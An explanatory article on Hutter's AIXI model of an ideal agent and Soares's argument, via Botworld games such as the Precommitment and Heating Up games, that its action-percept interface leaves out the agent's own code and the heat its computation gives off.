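# Does AIXI's input-output interface leave out the agent's own code and body?

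## What is AIXI, and what passes through its interface?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in a report titled *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out this calculation. Researchers use it as a definition of perfect performance and derive practical approximations from it.

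AIXI affects the world only through the actions it chooses. A physical agent also has other effects. Its hardware gives off heat, its calculations take time, and others may be able to read its code. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2014 and 2015 that AIXI controls none of these effects, and that the model therefore omits part of the problem any real agent faces. The dispute over his argument depends on details of how Hutter set up the model.

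### The loop of actions and percepts

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides time into turns, which he calls cycles. In turn $k$ the agent outputs one symbol, its action $a_k$. The environment then returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. Actions and observations may be as complex as one likes, as long as the number of possibilities is finite. For example, an observation could be a camera image and an action could be a limb movement. Rewards may be rare. An agent that plays chess might receive 1 for a win and 0 on every other turn. The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of $m$ turns.

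The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An agent's action may depend on the whole history, and a percept may depend on the whole history and the action just taken.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its intermediate calculations. Hutter specifies that these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment cannot read the agent's. How long the agent thinks doesn't matter either, because the environment waits for the next symbol.

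### Weighting the possible environments

An agent could calculate the best action if its environment were specified in advance. AIXI starts without this information, so it assigns a probability to each environment in its hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible. This class includes every computable environment.

Solomonoff's rule gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance that $\ell$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out that program. A ten-bit program, for example, gets 1/1024. The weights depend on the language the programs are written in. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the code first separates vegetables from fruit, the carrot needs one binary digit and each fruit needs two, so the carrot gets probability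 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter for each object gives each a probability of 1/3. AIXI uses the language of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program for any other Turing machine. Switching to a different universal machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be large.

AIXI learns by elimination. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different one, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions made this way converge to the true probabilities for any computable source of data. Over an infinite binary sequence, the total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, plus a constant.

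### The choice rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. It is easier to follow in two steps, with $e_i$ for the percept of turn $i$, that is, $o_i$ and $r_i$ together. The first step gives the weight $W$ of a possible course of events:

$$W(e_1\dots e_m \mid a_1\dots a_m) := \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

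The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits, and $U$ for the universal machine that runs it. The condition under the sum picks out the programs which, when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Their weights add up to $W$. The second step is the choice of an action:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\; W(e_1\dots e_m \mid a_1\dots a_m)$$

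The large bracket holds the total reward from the present turn $k$ to the last turn $m$.

To the left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in a turn, and each $\max$ takes the best action available in a turn. They alternate because a later action can respond to percepts that have not yet arrived when the agent plans. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best present action, whereas a $\max$ would return its expected reward. Every $q$ is deterministic, but this excludes nothing important, since a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

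The theory doesn't specify the last turn $m$, and some choices of it have odd results. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of AIXI that always looks $h$ turns ahead and has a button it can press. Each press gives a reward of −1 immediately, 10 after $h$ turns, and −100 on the turn after that. The agent keeps pressing because, each time it decides, the −100 from that press is one turn too far ahead for it to consider.

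### A small example

Suppose that an agent has two buttons, left and right, and three turns to live, and that only two environments are possible.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1 |

Environment A has twice the weight of B, so the agent gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. For the first turn alone, left is the better choice because it gives a certain reward of 0.5, while right gives an expected reward of 1/3.

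Because AIXI plans over all three turns, it presses right first instead of left. Pressing left every turn yields 1.5. Pressing right first reveals which environment the agent is in. In A it receives 0, then presses left twice, for a total of 1. In B it receives 1, then presses right twice more, for a total of 3. The expected total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67. Waiting until the second turn to press right would give an expected total of only 1.5.

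If the reward is 0, AIXI discards environment B, which would have given 1. That leaves all the weight on A, so AIXI presses left on both remaining turns.

A much simpler machine could have behaved the same way without using probabilities, by following a fixed list of instructions: press right, then press left twice after a 0 or right twice after a 1. A and B would each give it the same rewards as they would give the more complex machine.

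### What an environment cannot depend on

The list and the calculation are two programs for one policy. Sunehag and Hutter define a policy as a function from a history to the next action. A program is a particular piece of code that computes such a function, and many programs compute the same one. These programs may differ greatly in other ways. Hutter mentions, for example, that a task such as computing the digits of π may have a short, slow program and a long, fast one. But in his account of the agent, he uses $p$ for both the Turing machine and the function it computes, which causes no problems within his model.

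Treating two programs with the same policy as the same agent does no harm, because the model contains nothing that distinguishes them. An environment in Hutter's sense is a rule that gives the probability of each percept from the past percepts and the actions taken so far. The agent's code, running time, memory use and temperature are not inputs to this rule. If two programs with the same policy are connected to the same environment, their first actions agree, so the environment returns the same percept to both, or draws it from the same probabilities. After the same percept, their second actions agree too, and so on until the last turn. An environment may contain any fixed fact, but it cannot respond to a change of program that leaves the actions the same.

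The environment receives only the actions the agent takes, not even its whole policy. In the example, once the first press has given a reward of 0, environment A cannot reward the agent for what it would have done after a reward of 1.

Soares describes the separation between agent and environment as a wall with slits in it. Solomonoff's theory has one slit, through which the environment passes sensory data to the agent. Hutter added a second, through which the agent passes motor signals back. The wall has no other openings, so the mathematics leaves out side channels, meaning any way in which running the agent affects the world other than through its chosen actions.

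### Scoring agents

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. In the notation of Soares, who uses $A$ for an agent and $M$ for an environment, it is

$$LH(A) := \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

Here $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify the environment $M$, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward the agent $A$ collects in it. The sum runs over all computable environments in which that total stays between 0 and 1 for every agent. An agent with a high Legg-Hutter score does well across many environments, with the simple ones counting most.

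The two-button example fits this form if its rewards are divided by 3, so that no total exceeds 1. AIXI's policy then scores 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1, which is 5/48, while a policy of always pressing left scores 4.5/48. If the real environment is A, however, always pressing left collects more reward than AIXI's policy, because it uses no turn to experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal weights, and that AIXI's score is by definition the upper limit of the measure.

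The policy is the only feature of an agent that affects its score, so any two programs that compute the same policy receive the same score. The score also varies with the universal machine that fixes the weights. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, proved that unlucky or adversarial choices of weights make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

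### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI weighs a possible course of events by adding the weights of all the programs that would produce it. Some programs run forever without output, and no general method can determine whether a program that has produced nothing so far will ever produce the next symbol. One can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one that succeeds. The total rises towards the true value, but one can never tell how much is still missing. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable.

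Choosing an action is harder still, because AIXI has to compare such quantities. In 2012 Hutter described its actions as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike proved that they are not. When two actions are equally good, the guesses may switch between them forever, because no finite stage of the calculation reveals the tie. A program can, however, eventually settle on the actions of an agent that falls short of the optimum by at most a small margin fixed in advance.

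AIXI is thus more powerful than anything in the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not in AIXI's hypothesis class.

### AIXItl

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of length up to $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps. These programs are candidate agents, not candidate environments. On each turn, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

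A program could be selected by overstating its expected reward, so Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimate never exceeds the reward they can expect under the universal weights. Before the first turn, AIXItl generates every string up to a set length, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs that are no longer than $l$. On each turn it runs each of these programs for at most $t$ steps. If a program has not finished by then, its estimate counts as zero.

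There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so a turn takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l = 20$, that is about a million times $t$. With $l = 100$, which still allows only very short programs, $2^l$ has 31 digits. The search for proofs beforehand usually takes far more steps.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) called AIXItl "still superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". By 2003 the claim had narrowed to "effectively more intelligent", where "effectively" has a technical meaning. The theorem compares agents by the reward they can provably claim, and it covers only programs whose proofs are short enough for the search to find. Hutter grants that some programs may act well without being able to justify their actions in time, and that others may be sound even though no proof of their soundness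 exists.

AIXItl also exceeds the computing limit set for the agents it is compared with, needing roughly $2^l$ times as many steps per turn as any of them. Within the model, the extra steps carry no penalty because the environment does not change until the agent acts. The ranking counts only rewards that arrive through the loop of actions and percepts, so the theorem does not apply where the amount of computing affects what an agent receives.

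### Dualist and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Alexei can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

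Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same material as the rest of it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Other things in the world can alter her, and she can alter herself. There may also be copies of her elsewhere, which would make it unclear where her outputs end and the rest of the world begins.

Demski and Garrabrant present Hutter's formula as a good theory of Alexei. They call an agent like him dualistic because it stands outside its environment and is connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. In that paper, the distinguishing feature of a dualist is that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.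 An embedded agent, like Emmy, is part of its environment, and the environment computes it. Hutter's papers can mislead here because they describe AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment". He means that the loop connects AIXI to an environment, just as it connects Alexei to his game.

Alexei and Emmy also differ in how they can choose. Alexei can compare buttons by working out what the game would do after each one, because the game is a function of his input. Emmy has no such function. Her action is itself a fact about her world, and she will take only one. Demski and Garrabrant know of no satisfactory account of how she should evaluate the actions she doesn't take.

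## How can an agent's source code be an output it does not control?

Soares's argument came out of his work on Botworld, a toy world that he and Benja Fallenstein introduced in a 2014 report released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Botworld is a grid of cells inhabited by robots. Each robot's program is part of the grid, so other robots can read it. Introducing the report, Soares claimed that an agent which treats itself as separate from its environment would be "unable to understand" that the environment could interfere with its calculations, for instance by causing errors in its memory.

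Some readers thought "unable" was too strong. One suggested that such an agent merely starts without a model of its own body and has to build one. Another pointed out that people also deal with the world through inputs and outputs, yet can imagine dying. Soares answered that people affect the world in other ways too, since someone could scan their brains, for example. He was willing to call such effects outputs, but argued that AIXI then neglects some of its own outputs, including its source code.

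Later the same year, he developed this answer into an essay arguing that a physical AIXItl can do badly wherever its code matters to others, because its code affects the world but its actions do not determine its code.

### How Botworld works

In *Exploring Botworld*, a follow-up to the report, Soares explains that he and Fallenstein wanted simple, concrete versions of situations that formal models of AI handle clumsily, such as an agent having its source code read or spreading itself over several machines.

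*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares 2014) gives the rules of Botworld as a computer program. Each robot has an inventory, a processor, a memory, and a frame that limits how much it can carry. The memory is a row of registers numbered from zero. R0 holds the running program, R1 receives input, and R2 holds the robot's next command. On every turn, Botworld takes the command from each robot's R2, clears that register, and works out the combined result of all the commands. It then writes what happened into each robot's R1 and runs the robot's program for as many instructions as its processor allows.

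A robot has seven commands: move, lift an item, drop an item, inspect a robot, destroy a robot, build a new robot from parts, or pass. It normally sees only the frames and inventories of the robots around it, but inspecting a robot also reveals that robot's processor and full memory. To reprogram another robot, it has to destroy that robot, which leaves parts with blank registers on the ground, and then build a new robot from those parts with a program of its choice.

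None of the seven commands changes a robot's own registers. A robot can still rewrite itself, because the instructions in its program can write to any register, including R0. But this happens while the program is running and does not pass through R2.

Suppose a robot runs AIXItl, receiving percepts in register R1 and sending actions through register R2. (It could not run AIXI, which no program computes.) Hutter's definition of AIXItl determines which command goes into R2. The other registers hold whatever code and intermediate results the programmer's implementation needs. AIXItl could choose the program of a robot it builds, because it can issue commands to build one, but it has no command for choosing its own program.

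### The two-cell game

Soares's first example has two robots in neighbouring cells and lasts three turns. The left robot runs AIXI, and its player scores if a valuable item held by the right robot ends up in the left cell. The right robot moves left only if a visitor has been in its cell for two turns and an inspection shows that the visitor's code is exactly the smallest Turing machine that never acts. To win, the left robot must move right and then rewrite itself as that machine.

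Soares predicted that AIXI would find the winning strategy, move right, and then do nothing forever. Its behaviour would match the winning robot's, but its code would still be AIXI's, so the right robot would stay where it was.

Readers raised several objections to this account. The agent Soares described, which searches for the best agent program and copies its outputs, resembles AIXItl more than AIXI. One critic thought copying those outputs would be enough to win, because an instruction to rewrite oneself would take effect in the real world as soon as the agent issued it. But Botworld has no such command, so this would not work there. Another reader doubted that AIXI would even move right, because none of its available actions leads to the reward.

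Critics also objected that AIXI learns from experience, and that a single three-turn game gives it nothing to learn from. With more experience, it would discard every hypothesis in which moving right and then doing nothing brings the item home. Soares replied that he had assumed AIXI was already trained on the game, and he promised a more careful version.

### Control, representation and scoring

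The exchange mixed three claims about side channels such as readable code. The control claim is that AIXI's choice of actions does not determine what goes through the side channel. The representation claim is that no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class includes the side channel, so AIXI cannot learn about it. The scoring claim is that an agent's Legg-Hutter score does not depend on how well it uses the side channel.

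Any of these could be true without the others. A chess player's face might turn red whenever she plans an attack. If she knows this but can't prevent it, she can represent this side channel but not control it. If she plays all her rated games by post, her red face doesn't affect her rating, even though it would make her lose some games in a tournament hall.

Soares argues mainly for the control claim in his essay. He also holds that the Legg-Hutter score, as defined, does not apply directly to agents inside their environments, which supports the scoring claim. In the later discussion, he said that he was not making the representation claim in the essay, although he stood by his earlier remark about what such agents cannot understand. One of his most persistent critics agreed with him about control and objected only to the representation claim.

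AIXI cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, because of the amount of computing AIXI requires and not because of its interface. Such a world is outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that theorems which assume the true environment is in the class do not apply to it. AIXItl and Botworld are both computable, so AIXI can consider an environment that contains a robot running AIXItl, including every register in the robot's memory.

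### Two programs with one policy

The scoring claim follows from the fact that Hutter's environments respond only to actions. Let $V_\mu(p)$ be the expected total reward of program $p$ in environment $\mu$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ compute the same policy, then for every environment $\mu$

$$V_\mu(p_1) = V_\mu(p_2)$$

The two-cell game treats such programs differently. Let $p_1$ move right and then rewrite itself as the smallest machine that never acts. Let $p_2$ move right and then do nothing, keeping its original code. Neither program pays any attention to its percepts, and both give the same commands, so they compute the same policy. Now let the item be worth 1, and let $G(p)$ be the reward that program $p$ earns in the game. The right robot reads the code of each visitor and brings the item home only for $p_1$, so

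$$G(p_1) = 1, \qquad G(p_2) = 0$$

If some environment $\mu$ reproduced the game for every program, $V_\mu(p_1)$ would be 1 and $V_\mu(p_2)$ would be 0. But those two values must be equal, so no such environment exists.

This proof doesn't depend on the environments' weights or computability, so AIXI would have the same problem if it weighted its environments differently or also considered uncomputable ones. Averaging over environments doesn't help either, because each environment gives $p_1$ and $p_2$ the same reward, so their Legg-Hutter scores are equal.

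When many programs compute the same policy, AIXI's formula selects the policy but not which program computes it. This is the basis for the claim that the agent does not control its source code.

The representation claim does not follow. An environment can match the game for one program at a time. For $p_2$, an environment in which the right robot never moves, whatever the visitor does, predicts every percept that $p_2$ will receive. An environment could also describe the visitor's registers and the inspection in detail, as long as it treats the visitor's code as fixed. But no environment can contain the difference that another program with the same policy would have made, so AIXI cannot compare keeping its code with changing it.

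Hutter's environments cannot respond to AIXI's whole policy either, so nothing outside AIXI can make its rewards depend on how uncertain it is about its own decision. AIXI therefore escapes an impossibility theorem proved in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020). The paper also reports the objection that this protection is unrealistic, since other parts of the world could analyse any agent that belongs to the world. An observer might analyse only how the agent would behave, regardless of which program produces the behaviour. That case raises different questions from the two-cell game.

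### The Precommitment game

Soares's second game also takes place in two cells and lasts five turns. The player's robot, Rob, starts in the left cell with cargo worth 1 point. A robot named Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth 100 points and enough shields to survive any attack in the time available. At the end, the player scores the value of all cargo carried by robots in the left cell.

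Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but it drops its cargo on the third turn only if it has verified that Rob will do the same on that turn. Rob's program may be far too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega inspects Rob's first eight registers for a particular layout. This check is meant to reject every robot that would not drop its cargo, though it may also reject some that would.

| Register | Use or required content |
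|---|---|
| R0 | The program now running |
| R1 | Input |
| R2 | Output |
| R3 | Blank |
| R4 | The command to drop the first item carried |
| R5 | A wait loop, which then runs R6 |
| R6 | Code that copies R4 into R2, then runs R7 |
| R7 | A wait loop, which can then run any code |

The wait loop in R7 repeats until R2 is blank, which happens when Botworld takes the command out of it. Without the loop, a fast robot could write the drop command into R2, pass the inspection, and replace the command before Botworld read it. The blank register R3 is useful because Botworld's only copying instruction works only if a register it tests is blank.

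A robot that completes the trade spends its five turns as follows.

| Turn | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Waits |
| 2 | Waits, with its registers in order | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the cargo worth 1 | Drops the cargo worth 100 |
| 4 | Lifts the cargo worth 100 | May lift the cargo worth 1 |
| 5 | Moves left, home | |

The trade leaves Rob able to act later, whereas a robot that wins the two-cell game turns itself into a machine that never acts again. Rob can run any code after the wait loop in R7, and it needs to run some in the same round to pick up Omega's cargo and carry it home.

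### Why practice does not help AIXItl

Soares answers the complaint about one-shot games by allowing the Precommitment game to be repeated any number of times. Rob's registers keep their contents between rounds, so an AIXItl running on Rob can learn from every earlier round. It receives the value of the cargo in the left cell if it is there at the end of the round, and nothing otherwise.

AIXItl can send any command in the table above, so it can move right, wait, drop its cargo, try to lift something, and go home. But when Omega inspects Rob, it finds an implementation of AIXItl where the layout requires the code for the trade, so Omega keeps its own cargo. AIXItl's code stays the same in every round, so it can earn points only for its own cargo, at most 1 per round, while the robot that completes the trade earns 100. Soares stresses that AIXItl cannot get the larger reward even by accident.

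AIXItl need not make any wrong predictions. If a robot runs AIXItl's code, Omega keeps the cargo whatever commands the robot sends, and more practice could only make AIXItl more certain of this. The reward depends on a change to AIXItl's code, which is not among its actions, so experimenting with actions will not reveal it.

In their account of Emmy, the robot inside her world, Demski and Garrabrant say that an embedded agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. The robot that wins the Precommitment game uses this fact. Its program is one of its parts, and it can replace that program with another.

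### Is the game fair?

Soares argues that Omega's rule does not single out AIXItl. One can always invent a game that punishes a particular agent. If an observer paid every robot except those running AIXItl, for example, AIXItl's failure would prove very little. Omega, however, accepts any robot whose registers have the right layout, whatever else its memory contains, and Soares allows Rob to read Omega's code to learn the rule. Soares thinks any sufficiently rational agent should be able to win.

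Soares's evidence for this last point is weaker than his evidence that AIXItl loses. His winning program follows a fixed series of steps without learning anything, and he admits that it is hardly a rational agent. One critic argued that it wins because its author knew the rules, and that being part of its environment gives it no particular advantage over AIXItl. The game does prove that a small program can earn a reward that AIXItl cannot. But Soares did not produce a general learner that discovers how to earn it, and relied instead on the intuition that an ideal agent able to rewrite itself would work out what Omega wants after enough rounds.

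Another critic argued that people would fail a test equivalent to Rob's, because they cannot reprogram their own brains by force of will, so it seemed odd to blame AIXItl for the same limitation. Soares answered that human failure is no reason to stop caring about a problem. He was asking whether AIXItl is an ideal, and people are not ideal agents either.

Another objection is that AIXItl would win if it ran outside Botworld and wrote Rob's program. Its possible actions would then include the winning program, and after enough rounds it could learn which programs Omega rewards. Soares agrees. AIXItl fails only when it runs on Rob, which Soares takes as evidence for his argument, because anyone who builds an agent has to run it on some physical machine.

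This objection does show that failure depends on how a designer connects AIXItl to the robot. Hutter's mathematics requires a finite set of actions but does not specify what they do. One critic described the connection as a router between AIXItl and Rob's body, and attributed the failure entirely to the router. Rob could not enter Omega's cell, however intelligent AIXItl was, if the router could not send the command to move right. AIXItl might win if the router could write to Rob's registers.

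### Connecting the output to the code

The simplest repair is to let AIXItl's actions write directly to its own program. Soares had anticipated this and replied that the resulting agent is no longer AIXItl. It chooses its first action as AIXItl would, but by the next turn it may have replaced its code, and Hutter's definition may no longer describe it. His objection was formal, since a proof about AIXItl assumes that AIXItl will also choose the later actions. For example, one can prove that AIXI's predictions improve as it receives more data, but an agent that has overwritten its code might no longer make predictions at all.

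Mistakes of this kind can do serious damage in Botworld, because under Soares's rules a robot loses the contents of every register if its program contains an invalid instruction or runs out of memory. A rewired AIXItl that knows nothing about its own machinery will probably overwrite itself with something useless long before it finds the layout that Omega requires. One critic agreed but attributed the failure to ignorance of the environment, which would endanger any learner able to overwrite itself. The critic thought that such a learner could succeed only if it were hard to rewrite itself by accident.

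Soares had no proof that a rewired AIXItl would fail, and he left open the possibility that someone could train it to play well. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers have usually assumed, also without proof, that a different embedded version of AIXI fails.

### A virtual machine with a backup

A reader of Soares's essay proposed a more careful design, in which AIXItl can write whole programs for Rob without losing its own code. AIXItl runs on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated by another program. A fixed piece of code around it, the wrapper, repeats four steps:

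1. It gives AIXItl the current contents of Rob's registers as an observation.
2. It receives an action from AIXItl in the form of a complete new program.
3. It saves a backup of the present state, including AIXItl, in a register that is not running.
4. It replaces everything except the backup with the new program and runs it.

The new program could easily wreck the robot, so the design adds safeguards. AIXItl writes its programs in a language in which every program eventually stops and none has direct access to the backup. At the end of each program, the wrapper adds an instruction to reload the backup, so AIXItl returns when the program finishes.

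The agent is still AIXItl in Hutter's sense. Its percepts are descriptions of a robot, and its actions are programs for that robot. One of its turns may take much longer than a turn of Botworld, but Hutter's model places no limit on the time between an action and the next percept.

This design can win the Precommitment game. AIXItl could write one program that plays the entire round by moving right, putting the registers in order, making the trade, going home and reloading the backup. Omega checks only R0 to R7, so the backup can sit in R8. R7 may run any code after its wait loop, including the remaining moves and the instruction to reload. Omega would find the layout it requires and drop its cargo.

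The proposal needs two adjustments. A wait loop stops only because Botworld blanks R2, so the designer would have to permit this loop in a language that otherwise accepts only programs certain to stop by themselves. The processor must also be fast enough for AIXItl to finish its calculation between the end of one round and the first move of the next. Botworld fixes the number of instructions a processor runs per turn, and AIXItl needs a vast number to choose an action. Soares allows Rob a machine large enough for a big AIXItl, so it seems fair to allow a fast one too.

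AIXItl would still have to find the right program among a vast number of others, which is a difficult but ordinary learning problem. The reward now depends on its actions, so it can learn from experience which programs work, and a single lucky attempt would earn 100 points. Soares's statement that no AIXItl can ever obtain the large reward therefore holds for the connection he described, where AIXItl controls R2 alone, but not for this one. He conceded in the discussion that someone could probably build a useful version with access to its program registers, but he thought this a backward way to study self-modification when researchers could start from models designed for the purpose.

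In this design, AIXItl does not control the wrapper or the backup. Suppose Omega inspected every register and traded only with robots that had no other program in memory. AIXItl could write a program that met all of Omega's other conditions, but the wrapper would have saved the backup before running that program, and Omega would find the backup. The design also fails in the two-cell game, because a robot carrying a backup copy of AIXItl is not the smallest machine that never acts. AIXItl also does not choose how long its calculation runs or how much heat the calculation gives off.

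The reader who proposed the design recognised that an observer might place conditions on the backup, and suggested letting AIXItl's programs decide where to store it and how to restore it. If Omega wanted a certain register empty, AIXItl could save itself elsewhere. A formal check would confirm that each program restores AIXItl. AIXItl would then control the backup's location, but the check and the code that applies it would remain fixed.

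The argument from two programs also applies to wrappers. Two wrappers may pass on the same percepts and run the same programs but differ in their own code. An observer who reads that code can reward one wrapper and not the other. Even when AIXItl's actions are whole programs, no environment it could be facing reproduces this difference. However much of the robot's memory a designer adds to the set of actions, an observer can make rewards depend on any code that stays fixed from turn to turn. If AIXItl can overwrite all of its code, nothing guarantees that it will still be AIXItl on the next turn.

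## What changes when an agent's own computation gives off heat?

AIXItl loses the Precommitment game because Omega can read Rob's registers. Few rivals have that kind of access to each other. Heat is much easier to observe, since anyone with a thermometer can tell whether a nearby machine is working hard.

The heat from a machine also depends on how much it computes, and many programs compute more on some turns than on others. Such a program could give off less heat by computing less, without changing its code. AIXItl's code also stays the same from turn to turn, but AIXItl has no way to reduce its heat by computing less.

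### The least heat a computer can produce

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$Q \geq k_B\, T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a standard value, so that its old value is lost. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is roughly $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

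Real computers give off far more heat than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can perform about $10^{15}$ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations per second. That comes to $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Each operation changes many bits, so the gap per bit is smaller, but still very large.

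Even a machine that reached the Landauer limit would get hot if it ran AIXItl. With programs of up to 100 bits, AIXItl runs about $2^{100}$ candidates on every turn. If it erased a single bit for each of them, it would release at least 3.6 billion joules per turn, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours. In principle, a computer can avoid erasing anything by storing its intermediate results and later reversing the steps that produced them, but ordinary computers don't work this way.

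### Cooperate or exploit

Soares introduced the Heating Up game near the end of his 2014 essay *Failures of an embodied AIXI* as a more realistic companion to the Precommitment game. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

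Rob can exploit only after a long calculation, which may heat it up enough for Omega to notice. Omega cannot see what Rob is calculating, but it measures Rob's temperature and defects if and only if Rob has heated up. If Rob knows this rule, it should skip the calculation and cooperate, for a payoff of 2.

Suppose they play 100 rounds. Rob cools down between rounds, and each round needs a new calculation, so an exploit found in one round is useless in the next. A simple program that always sends the command to cooperate does almost no computing, so Rob stays cool, Omega cooperates, and the program earns 200.

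AIXItl has to run its candidate programs before it can send any command, so Rob is already hot by the time AIXItl chooses to cooperate, and Omega defects. AIXItl earns 1 point in that round, the same as if it had exploited. After 100 rounds it has 100 points, whatever commands it sent. Even if the simple cooperator were one of its candidates and AIXItl followed that program's advice in every round, it would still have to run all the others.

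As in the Precommitment game, AIXItl can lose without making a wrong prediction. It correctly learns that cooperating and exploiting each yield a payoff of 1. Rob would get 2 by calculating less, but none of AIXItl's commands reduces how much it calculates. In Soares's words, it "can't even consider suspending expensive computations".

The earlier argument about two programs with the same policy applies here too. A program could perform AIXItl's whole calculation, ignore the result and cooperate. It would have the same policy as the simple cooperator but earn 100 instead of 200.

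### Staying hot on purpose

One reader of the essay thought Rob could instead run hot in every round and still cooperate most of the time. Omega then couldn't use Rob's temperature to predict its next move. Omega would lose by defecting every time, and might do better to ignore the thermometer.

The payoffs support this if Rob doesn't exploit Omega too often. Suppose Rob is always hot and exploits at random in a fraction $q$ of the rounds. If Omega always cooperates, it averages $2(1-q)$ per round, which is more than the 1 it gets by defecting as long as $q$ is below one half. Rob then averages $2+q$. With $q = 0.4$, Omega gets 1.2 per round and Rob gets 2.4, more than the 2 a simple cooperator gets.

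AIXItl already runs hot in every round, so it would meet the first half of this plan by default. It would still need to learn not to exploit Omega too often. AIXItl can learn how Omega responds to frequent exploits in the usual way, because that response depends on Rob's actions. The reader did not claim that AIXItl would find the strategy, and noted that Omega could keep defecting, even at a loss to itself, to punish Rob for hiding its intentions.

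Soares accepted that other strategies may work against an Omega that has not committed itself to its rule. In his game, Omega openly follows the rule regardless of the consequences. This makes AIXItl's loss certain, but the loss then depends on an opponent that reacts to heat even when the heat gives it no information.

### A box with a thermometer

The second version of the game has no opponent. In his 2015 report, Soares describes an agent facing a box that contains ten prizes and is meant to give each agent one. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash. A hash function turns an input into a short code that is easy to compute, but finding the input from the code can take an enormous number of guesses. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and every prize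 in it.

The reward is 0 for an agent that overheats, 1 for a cool agent that chooses P, and 10 for a cool agent that manages X. AIXItl overheats before it can choose, so it gets 0, while a program that only outputs P gets 1. Staying hot on purpose doesn't help, because the thermometer has no interests that could make ignoring the heat worthwhile.

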